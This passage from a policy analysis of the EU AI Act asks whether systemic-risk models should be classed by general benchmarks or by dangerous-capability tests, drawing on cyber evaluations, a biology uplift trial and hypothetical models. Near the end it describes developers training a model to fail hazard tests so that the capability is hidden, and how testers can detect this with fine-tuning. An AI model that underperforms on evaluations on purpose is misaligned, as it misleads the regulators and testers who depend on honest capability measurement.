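Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations between general benchmarks. METR's time-horizon results include models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. In a newsletter post, Epoch AI says this wide range helps to explain some high correlations on tests where current models do differ, such as METR's time horizons. Fiction.liveBench, also in the collection, covers only models released since December 2024, a period short enough for different tests to rank the models differently. The choice of models may also affect how many kinds of ability researchers find. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes disagreement about that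 number partly to changes in which AI systems researchers have tested.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) reports how four models did on an open-ended version of WMDP's chemistry questions. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70–75% correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. WMDP has about 400 chemistry questions, so if the open-ended version kept most of them, the margin of error is about five points and chance cannot explain the gaps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was near the top of the ranking of general ability that Hobbhahn and colleagues calculated in early 2025, yet it scored at least 15 points below GPT-4o on this hazard test.

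The researchers could test only the released versions, which had safety training. They chose WMDP because its questions are mild enough that models rarely refuse them, but refusals may still explain some of the gap. They also tested only four models and one subject. The example shows that leading models can differ a lot on a hazard test, but not how often they do.

### Cyber skills in the spring of 2026

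Testers have more results on recent models for cyber than for any other hazard. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tracks the length of cyber task that the best models can complete, much as METR does for software. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, gives the model at most 2.5 million tokens per task and finds the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which means it almost triples in a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth in a year.

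Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six tasks that take experts more than eight hours, and GPT-5.5 on five of the six. AISI considers it unclear whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Because the models come from rival companies, AISI suggested that the gains were not limited to one model family, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

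General ability did not jump the way AISI's cyber results did. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, slightly faster than the 14 points a year that an Epoch AI analysis from the same month found for the trend since September 2024.

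The two measures are hard to compare directly because a point on Epoch AI's index is not a fixed amount of ability, and steady growth in points may well go together with exponential growth in task length. Still, if the relationship between the two were constant, a jump would have appeared on both measures or on neither. AISI's other comparison is cleaner because it uses task length throughout. From METR's data, AISI calculates that the length of software tasks that models can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months if Mythos Preview is included. Mythos Preview therefore hardly changed the software trend, although it broke the cyber trend.

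Both findings are weaker because neither set of tests can reliably measure the most capable models. AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and few humans have been timed on them. Without the token limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a task length. METR considers its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The evidence better supports the view that cyber ability pulled ahead of general ability in the spring of 2026, though nobody can say precisely by how much. Before then, the two had grown at a similar pace, with task lengths doubling every 4.7 months for cyber and every 4.2 months for software.

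Trends like these track only the best model at each date, so they cannot show whether the second-best model on general benchmarks is also second-best at cyberattack. They do show that the frontier can advance at different rates in general and dangerous capabilities. A model close to the leaders in both in March could have been close only on general benchmarks by May.

Results can also change without a new release. AISI tested an early and a later version of Mythos Preview, and only the later one completed the attacks on both of the institute's simulated networks. It finished "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack, in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It also finished "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Neither network has any defenders.

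### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, provide another way to compare the two bases. They usually trail the best closed models. Testers can measure the lag by finding the older closed model that an open one matches and counting the months between their release dates. If open models trail by the same number of months on general and cyber tests, both comparisons will tend to give the same result for them.

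AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that these models trail the frontier on cyber by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 70 short cyber tasks and on its simulated networks. For general ability, Epoch AI estimates a lag of about 4 months, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using outside data, puts the gap between open and closed models at 4 to 8 months. These ranges overlap, and on their own they give no reason to think that open models are much further behind on cyber than in general.

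Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's counterpart, also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the US frontier on a combined measure of capability.

| Model | Measure | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
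| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Simulated networks | More than 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's combined measure | About 8 months |

DeepSeek V4 Pro's cyber results are mixed. Its lag is shorter on short cyber tasks than on the combined measure, which might suggest that it is relatively good at cyber, but on the simulated networks it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not among the best models at cyber at the time. The two kinds of cyber test therefore differ about as much from each other as the short tasks do from the combined measure. CAISI's combined measure may also not be purely general, because it may include cyber. Its earlier evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, covered cyber, software engineering, science and mathematics,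 and it would be odd to leave cyber out of the combined figure for DeepSeek.

AISI treats its results on simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. A model may also stop halfway through a network attack because it lacks a cyber skill or because it cannot keep to a long plan, and the number of steps it completes does not distinguish the two. Keeping to a long plan is a general ability that METR's time horizon would also reflect. This may be why long attacks separate models more than short tasks do.

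The institute warns that it tested only cyber capabilities and that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn", so the 4-to-7-month figure cannot be used for weapons knowledge or persuasion. It also says that its result does not predict whether future open-weight models will repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it is uncertain whether the gap will change.

A later test supports that caution. In July, AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and CAISI (2026) published their preliminary findings. They used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards exploiting each of 41 real faults in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder, while TechInformed gives 32% for Kimi K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 did not manage to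 run its own code through any of the faults, whereas the strongest models did so for 20 on average.

GLM-5.2 trails the leaders by only four months on short cyber tasks but scores less than a third as much as they do on a hard one. A lag in months hides this difference because models improved so quickly during that time. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so refusals do not explain the gap. However, the gap was measured on a single benchmark, which makes the estimate for Kimi K3 uncertain too.

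### From test scores to laboratory results

Scores on a hazard test can follow general ability closely and still be weak evidence of harm, since most attacks also require a person to use what the model provides. The only large public experiment on this for laboratory biology is the trial mentioned earlier, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the best AI models of the time, and the other 76 the internet alone. Over eight weeks, each participant had up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions to work through tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Nobody told participants which methods or materials to use.

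The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues chose models that scored well on biology benchmarks, some at or above expert level, and the developers' safety filters were off. Many people would have expected a large effect from those scores, and a survey of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without.

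The trial doesn't show that AI gave no help. The interval runs from a success rate about a quarter as high to one more than two and a half times as high, because so few people in either group finished. By the researchers' own calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. The other results lean towards a modest benefit:

- 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that just misses the usual standard for statistical significance.
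- The AI group finished growing cells about six days earlier on average.
- A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.
- When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The researchers offer two explanations for the gap between benchmark scores and laboratory results. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. The models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. The participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, which suggests that manual skills are easier to learn from watching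 than from reading.

The trial was also limited to models from mid-2025, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added only in the last weeks. Later models may be better at the steps where these failed. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

The result weakens the link between exam scores and real harm for virology exams as well as general ones, so it is weaker evidence for choosing between the two comparison bases than it seems. Recital 111 calls for tests that strongly predict systemic risk, and neither kind of exam has met that standard for beginners in a laboratory. Simulated network attacks avoid part of the problem because the model carries out the attack itself instead of instructing a beginner, but they are still limited by the lack of defenders.

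### What nobody has measured

The most useful study would rank the leading models of a single period on a general basket of benchmarks and on each of the Code's four risks, with the same tools and token limits and with refusals removed. Nobody appears to have published one. Developers have most of the data for their own models, but their set-ups differ, and the results of the most sensitive tests often stay private.

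Even a well-run study would be limited by sample size, because only a handful of models are near the frontier at any time. If researchers tested ten of them and found a correlation of 0.5 between general and cyber scores, the 95% interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.86, so the true relationship could be slightly negative or very strong. Adding older models would narrow the interval, but it would also bring back the wide range of ability that makes the correlation look stronger than it is among the leading models. A regulator therefore cannot settle a close case by citing a correlation, however high, and has to run the hazard test on the model in question.

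Even rough correlations are unavailable for manipulation and loss of control. Ren and colleagues' hazard results cover only biology, chemistry and cyber, and their figures for sycophancy and similar behaviour measure propensities rather than capabilities. METR's time horizon correlates with general benchmarks, but it is only an indirect measure of loss of control.

Trials with people also lag behind new models. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, commissioned by AISI, reports a randomised trial in which 157 participants attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. The trial concerns attackers who are less skilled than expert researchers, and help from a model might matter most to this group. The trial ended before AISI published its results on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so it cannot show how much those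 models would help such attackers.

Trials that compare a stronger model with a weaker one are rare. In its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025), Anthropic reported a small trial on acquiring biological weapons. One group used Opus 4, another used Sonnet 4, and a third used only the internet. Hong and colleagues let participants switch freely between models from three companies, so their data cannot show whether people using the model with the highest general score did better. A larger version of Anthropic's trial would help show whether a general score predicts uplift, but comparing models close in ability would require very large groups.

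## Which models would the two comparisons classify differently?

Models A and B are deliberately extreme. Four more realistic cases show where the two comparisons give different answers. In some of them, another rule, such as the definition of a general-purpose AI model, determines the classification before anyone looks at a test score.

### ESM3, a protein model

EvolutionaryScale developed ESM3, a model for designing proteins. A user enters what they know about a protein, such as part of its amino acid chain, its three-dimensional shape or keywords for its function, and ESM3 fills in the rest. The largest of the three versions has 98 billion parameters. Researchers can download the smallest, with 1.4 billion, for free, but the company offers the other two only through an online service with safety filters.

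Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, argue that the Act's systemic-risk duties should cover ESM3. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests and turning it into a weapon. They based these ratings on ESM3's documentation, not on experiments. They acknowledge that their scheme simplifies practical obstacles such as obtaining materials and avoiding detection, and that specialists disagree about how much such tools add to the danger. Their analysis is a good reason to test ESM3, but not evidence that it would help anyone carry out an attack.

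Despite its title, the paper concludes that the Act does not currently regulate ESM3 in any meaningful way. ESM3 clearly meets the condition in Article 3(63) about integration into other products, since other software can use its output to screen and rank proteins. The recitals give mixed guidance on whether it is general enough and can do a wide enough range of tasks. Under Recital 98, a model with at least a billion parameters should count as general if its developer trained it on a large amount of data by self-supervision (without human labels). Recital 99 gives models that generate text, audio, images or video as the typical examples.

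The Commission's rule of thumb gives less support for including ESM3, because the model generates neither language nor images or video. The Commission explains that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output gives it such a wide range of abilities. The chains of amino acids that ESM3 generates are not language in this sense.

The smallest version probably also falls short of the rule's threshold of 10^23 FLOP of training compute. Qureshi and colleagues put its training compute at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, but this looks too high. Meta's figure for Llama 3.1 405B can be reproduced by multiplying 6 operations × parameters × training tokens. For the smallest version's 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens they cite, the same calculation gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. For the largest version's 98 billion parameters, it gives 4.5 ×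 10^23 FLOP, which is much closer to the published figure, so that figure may belong to the largest version.

The guidelines also give examples of models that the Commission considers too narrow even at 10^24 FLOP, including one that only plays chess or video games, one that only upscales images, and one that only models weather patterns or physical systems. ESM3 most resembles the last one.

A lawyer who wanted to include ESM3 would have two arguments. First, the European Commission accepts that a model can fail the rule of thumb and still, "exceptionally", be general enough to count. Second, the Commission wrote in its 2024 questions and answers that a model can be general within a single type of data if that type is "flexible enough". ESM3 designs proteins, predicts their structure and identifies their function, and the lawyer could call these distinct tasks.

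ESM3's tasks are all about proteins, which weakens the case for calling it general. Hacker and Holweg (2025), in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, defend a wider idea of generality, under which a model that only writes code is not narrow because code runs hospitals, banks and power grids. The Commission's final guidelines support this view to the extent that they count code as text. The same argument would help ESM3's case a little, since proteins matter in medicine, farming and industry. But weather forecasts matter to farmers, airlines and power companies too, and the Commission still treats a weather model as narrow. The method that Burden and colleagues propose for measuring generality would not help ESM3's case either, because ESM3 cannot read questions that test comprehension or logical reasoning.

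Suppose the Commission nevertheless accepted that ESM3 was general-purpose. Its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP, so it would be classified as a systemic risk only if the Commission designated it. Qureshi and colleagues point out that Annex XIII gives biological sequences as an example of a relevant input type, and that ESM3 is among the best models for protein design. The Commission would still need to show that ESM3's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models. ESM3 could not answer any question in the general basket, take a virology exam, attack a network or persuade anyone. A comparison on dangerous capabilities would therefore also miss it unless the regulator added a test of protein design, on which ESM3 might beat every leading chatbot.

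Qureshi and colleagues suggest four remedies. The Commission could designate ESM3 now under a broad reading of "generality". This would be quickest, but the provider could cite the Commission's own guidelines to challenge the designation. The Commission could instead revise the guidelines before designating ESM3, so that they cover models that are general within one field. That would be easier to defend in court, but it might also cover harmless scientific models, whose developers would need documentation and a copyright policy. Parliament and the Council could amend Article 51 so that a model no longer has to be general-purpose to be classified as a systemic risk. Finally, the EU could use other laws, such as its export controls on dual-use goods, which do not currently list biological models.

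### A frontier model with filtered training data

Model D was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and matches the leading models on every general benchmark. Its developer removed documents about weapons and dangerous pathogens from the training data. Suppose D scores 24% on a virology exam and the leading models score 50%.

On general benchmarks, D clearly belongs in the upper tier. Its classification on dangerous capabilities depends on the other tests. If matching the leaders on one hazard is enough, completing the network attack would qualify D. It would probably qualify on loss of control too, because the time horizon used to measure that risk mostly reflects general skill at long tasks, which D has. Filtering would take D out of the upper tier only if the regulator tested for weapons and cyber alone and D was weak at both.

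The compute presumption applies to D. To rebut it, the provider would have to present filtering as one of the model's "specific characteristics" under Article 52(2), because the Commission would not count a mitigation.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of data filtering, describes the technique in its subtitle as building "tamper-resistant safeguards" into open-weight language models, meaning that people who download the model have trouble training the missing knowledge back in. The word "safeguards" makes it harder for a provider to argue that filtering is a characteristic of the model. So does the Code of Practice, which gives filtering and cleaning the training data as an example of a safety mitigation. The filter may also still be only a plan when the provider notifies the Commission, and planned mitigations do not count either.

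The provider's best reply is that the missing knowledge is a fact about D's capabilities. The Commission dates the start of a model's life from the large pre-training run, and the filtering came before that run, so no unfiltered version of D ever existed. The main reason for ignoring safeguards is also weaker here, because a provider can switch off an output filter in minutes but would have to train D further on the missing documents to restore the knowledge.

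This reply is convincing for virology as long as the provider uses test results, rather than a description of the filter, to prove that the knowledge is missing. The tests would have to include attempts to retrain the model. Developers can also use unlearning to make a finished model "forget" a subject, but the case for treating that as a characteristic is weaker because traces of the knowledge may remain. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, another of the Joint Research Centre's external studies, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) note that training a model to master or forget weapons knowledge could change whether it counts as a systemic risk, but they do not say how the Commission should decide.

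Filtering also leaves D able, through its general ability, to use virology papers that a user pastes in or that it finds with a search tool. D might score 24% from memory and 42% with a search tool, while the leading models score 50% and 55%. The regulator would have to decide which of D's results counts. Annex XIII refers to the tools a model can access, which supports counting the result with search.

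Winning the argument would in any case settle only the weapons risk, and D would still match the leaders at coding, planning and persuasion.

### A weaker model tuned for cyberattack

Suppose a developer trains Model E with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and publicly releases its weights. E scores 70% on GPQA Diamond, 25 points behind the leaders, and completes 6 of the 30 steps in the network attack. A security company downloads E, fine-tunes it on records of successful attacks with 5 × 10^22 FLOP, and sells the result. The new model still scores 70% on GPQA Diamond, but it completes all 30 steps of the attack.

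It is unclear whether anyone could do this so cheaply. Long attacks also require a model to keep to a plan, and a model may not learn that general ability from a set of attack records. In July 2026, open-weight models were still far behind the leading models on the hard browser-exploit test. But a smaller improvement, such as from 6 steps to 20, would raise the same legal questions.

Only the dangerous-capability comparison would include the tuned model. But the law has to identify a provider before either comparison matters. Under section 3.2 of the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

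The security company used 1%, equivalent to about 66 of the A100 chips in Heim and Koessler's calculation running at full speed for four weeks. It would have needed 33 times as much compute to reach a third.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because training compute is roughly proportional to a model's parameters multiplied by the amount of training data, so the same data set takes more compute on a larger model. In effect, a company reaches the threshold when it trains a model on about a third as much data as the original developer did. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be 5.2 trillion tokens. Hardly anyone fine-tunes on that scale, and the Commission expects few modifications to meet the criterion at present.

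If the company cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original took, the Commission substitutes a fixed figure. For an original without systemic risk, that figure is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22. The security company used more than that, 5 × 10^22 FLOP, so it becomes a provider if E's developer kept the compute secret, but not if the developer published it.

The criterion is only indicative, and completing 30 steps instead of 6 is surely a significant change in capability, so the Commission could still treat the company as a provider. But the company would then have only the basic duties, such as documentation limited to the modification. The modified model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities only if the original was already in the upper tier, and E was not, so the Commission would have to hear about the model and designate it. According to The Brussels Times'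 *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the Commission has launched a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on general-purpose models, which could bring such a case to its attention.

E's original developer would not have to deal with the risk either, because only providers in the upper tier have to assess systemic risk. If E were in that tier, its developer would have to consider that a buyer might tune it for attacks. The Commission reasons that a provider cannot foresee how a very large modification will change a model's systemic risk, which implies that it can foresee the effects of smaller ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that developers could make such predictions reliably, since they know of no technique for bounding how much fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour.

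The result would differ if E's own developer had done the fine-tuning. The one-third rule would not apply, because the Commission would regard the tuned version as the same model. The developer would be the provider of a model that, like Model B, completes the whole attack.

Companies could also stay under the threshold by working in stages. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that the Commission does not explain whether a company must add up successive modifications. Four rounds of 10% each would total 40%. The AI Office's April 2025 draft had a separate rule for models with systemic risk, which Hacker and Holweg describe as also making a modifier a provider if its compute pushed the combined total above 10^25 FLOP. Section 3.2 of the final guidelines contains no such rule. A company that adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10^24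 brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25, but adds only 22% of the original's compute.

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third rule and add a second test, which they call consequence scanning. A company that modifies a model would assess what could go wrong in a structured, fairly simple way, and it would count as a provider if it found major risks, however little compute it had used. They argue that even a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour sharply and unexpectedly. The security company would certainly be covered, since it trained the model to attack networks. The drawback is that every company that modifies a model would have to do the assessment, and one with something to hide would do it badly.

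Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring how much the model's behaviour has changed. Their preferred method takes the model's scores in the four cognitive domains of Burden and colleagues before and after the modification and adds up the differences:

d = Σ |C_original − C_modified|

Suppose E scores 3.5 in all four domains, and fine-tuning raises its score for quantitative and logical reasoning to 3.6 and leaves the others unchanged. The distance is 0.1, which is below any sensible threshold. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that this method will not flag a model that has improved at only a few tasks. They also describe a method that compares two models' answers question by question and adjusts for agreement by chance. It would detect the change in E on a set of cyber questions. But it measures only how much the answers differ, so a model that had lost all its knowledge of networks could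 also score as a large change.

### A large model that trails on both counts

Llama 3.1 405B is well over the compute threshold but scores below GPT-4o on the formula of Hobbhahn and colleagues. Suppose a developer notified the Commission today of a new model that had the same compute and scores and also completed 4 of the 30 steps in the network attack.

Neither comparison would put this model in the upper tier, but the compute presumption does, so its provider, like Model C's, would have to contest the classification. Using either set of benchmarks would correct the mistake, so this case gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

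Hacker and Holweg would reach a different result for a model that was once near the frontier. They argue that "most advanced" should refer to the models that led when the Act came into force in August 2024, or to a fairly stable level of ability. A model such as Llama 3.1 405B would then stay in the upper tier after a successor appeared. They also argue that a moving comparison is incompatible with the fixed compute threshold in Article 51(2).

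The text favours the Commission's moving level, since the definition of high-impact capabilities includes no date and even the compute threshold can be updated under Article 51(3). Hacker and Holweg have a better argument from the law's purpose, because users may be at even greater risk from an old model if its developer stops maintaining it. But an attacker who can get a much stronger model has little reason to use the old one, so the harm the old model adds may well fall.

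### The four cases side by side

The table assumes that a model has to match the leaders on only one dangerous capability.

| Model | General benchmarks | Dangerous capabilities | Likely result under the current rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3 | Not in the upper tier; cannot take the tests | Only if the regulator tests protein design | Outside Chapter V unless the Commission treats it as general-purpose |
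| D, with filtered data | In the upper tier | In the upper tier unless it is weak on every hazard tested | In the upper tier through compute; rebuttal unlikely to succeed |
| E, after fine-tuning | Not in the upper tier | In the upper tier | Outside unless the Commission designates it |
| Llama 3.1 405B, if new today | Not in the upper tier | Not in the upper tier | In the upper tier through compute until the Commission accepts a rebuttal |

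The tuned version of E is the only model that the two comparisons clearly classify differently. They could also classify D differently if the regulator tested few hazards. For ESM3 and the Llama model, the definition of a general-purpose model and the compute presumption matter more than the choice of benchmarks.

### Weighing the two errors

A classification rule can miss a dangerous model or burden a harmless one. Hacker and colleagues warn that a rule based on compute alone may do both, missing small systems deeply embedded in critical infrastructure and including large models that society hardly uses.

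A simple formula shows what the choice depends on. Let p be the probability that a model would contribute to a large-scale attack, H the harm it would add, r the share of that harm that the Article 55 duties would prevent, and K the cost of complying. The duties are worth imposing if

p × r × H > K

Suppose compliance costs €5 million, an attack would do €10 billion of harm and the duties would prevent a tenth of it. Classification is then worthwhile if the probability p exceeds 0.5%, or 1 in 200. These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate p for a real model with any confidence, but they show why a regulator might accept several unnecessary classifications to avoid one serious omission. That argument fails if attackers can easily get a better model, because H is then close to zero for the older one and even a low compliance cost is wasted.

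Other laws can still apply to a missed model. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that substantially modifies a model can be liable for defects under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. That gives the security company a reason to be careful about whom it sells to. Liability does little about criminals who download E and tune it for their own use, because they will neither sell the model nor notify the Commission. Only E's original developer could make that harder, for example by filtering the data before release, but under a general comparison the developer has no duty to consider doing so.

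### Smaller European providers

Few small companies train large models, and Hacker and Holweg note that developing an entirely new one rarely makes economic sense. Most adapt existing models instead. A comparison on general benchmarks would hardly ever place these adapted models in the systemic-risk tier, since fine-tuning a weak model for one task seldom makes it match the world's best models in general capabilities.

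A comparison on dangerous capabilities would sometimes classify a specialist company's model as a systemic risk. A likely example is a start-up that tunes a model to find security holes in its customers' networks. It might have fifteen employees but would owe the same four duties as OpenAI, and the evaluations the Code recommends could occupy much of its staff for months. Recital 109 limits a modifier's duties to the modification, but the Commission applies that limit only to documentation, the copyright policy and the data summary. If it applied the limit to Article 55 as well, the start-up could assess only the cyber skills it had added and leave the rest to the original developer, provided that developer had made an assessment.

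Hacker and Holweg propose simpler compliance procedures for small companies, while leaving them fully liable for harm. This seems fairer than a blanket exemption, because a network attack does as much damage whether a large or a small company made the model. The Commission's relative threshold already protects small companies. The Commission intended it to avoid discouraging people from modifying small models, but in practice it exempts nearly everyone who modifies any model.

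### Incentives to score badly or stay narrow

The choice of comparison would also affect developers' incentive to make safer models. Filtering out weapons data could spare a developer the extra duties if the EU compared dangerous capabilities, but not if it compared general ability, because the model would be in the upper tier anyway.

A developer that merely hid the capability, for instance by training the model to fail virology questions, would get the same reward. Testers can try to tell whether the capability is hidden or missing by briefly fine-tuning the model on the subject. If its score jumps, the knowledge was probably already there. If the score rises slowly, as it should when the developer filtered the data well, the original low score was genuine. This test costs more than setting an exam and requires access to the model's parameters or to a fine-tuning service.

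A developer could also release a model that is weak at cyberattack and have a partner add that capability while staying under the one-third threshold. The Commission has partly anticipated this, because its rules for modifiers cover only companies that are not acting on the original provider's behalf. If the partner was acting for the developer, its work would count as the developer's own, but that relationship would be difficult to prove without a written agreement.

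A company can avoid Chapter V entirely by keeping its model narrow. If EvolutionaryScale added a general chat function to ESM3, for example, it would risk making ESM3 a general-purpose model under the Act, even if the model became no better at designing proteins. Comparing dangerous capabilities would not remove the incentive to keep models narrow, because the Act applies either comparison only to models that are already general-purpose.
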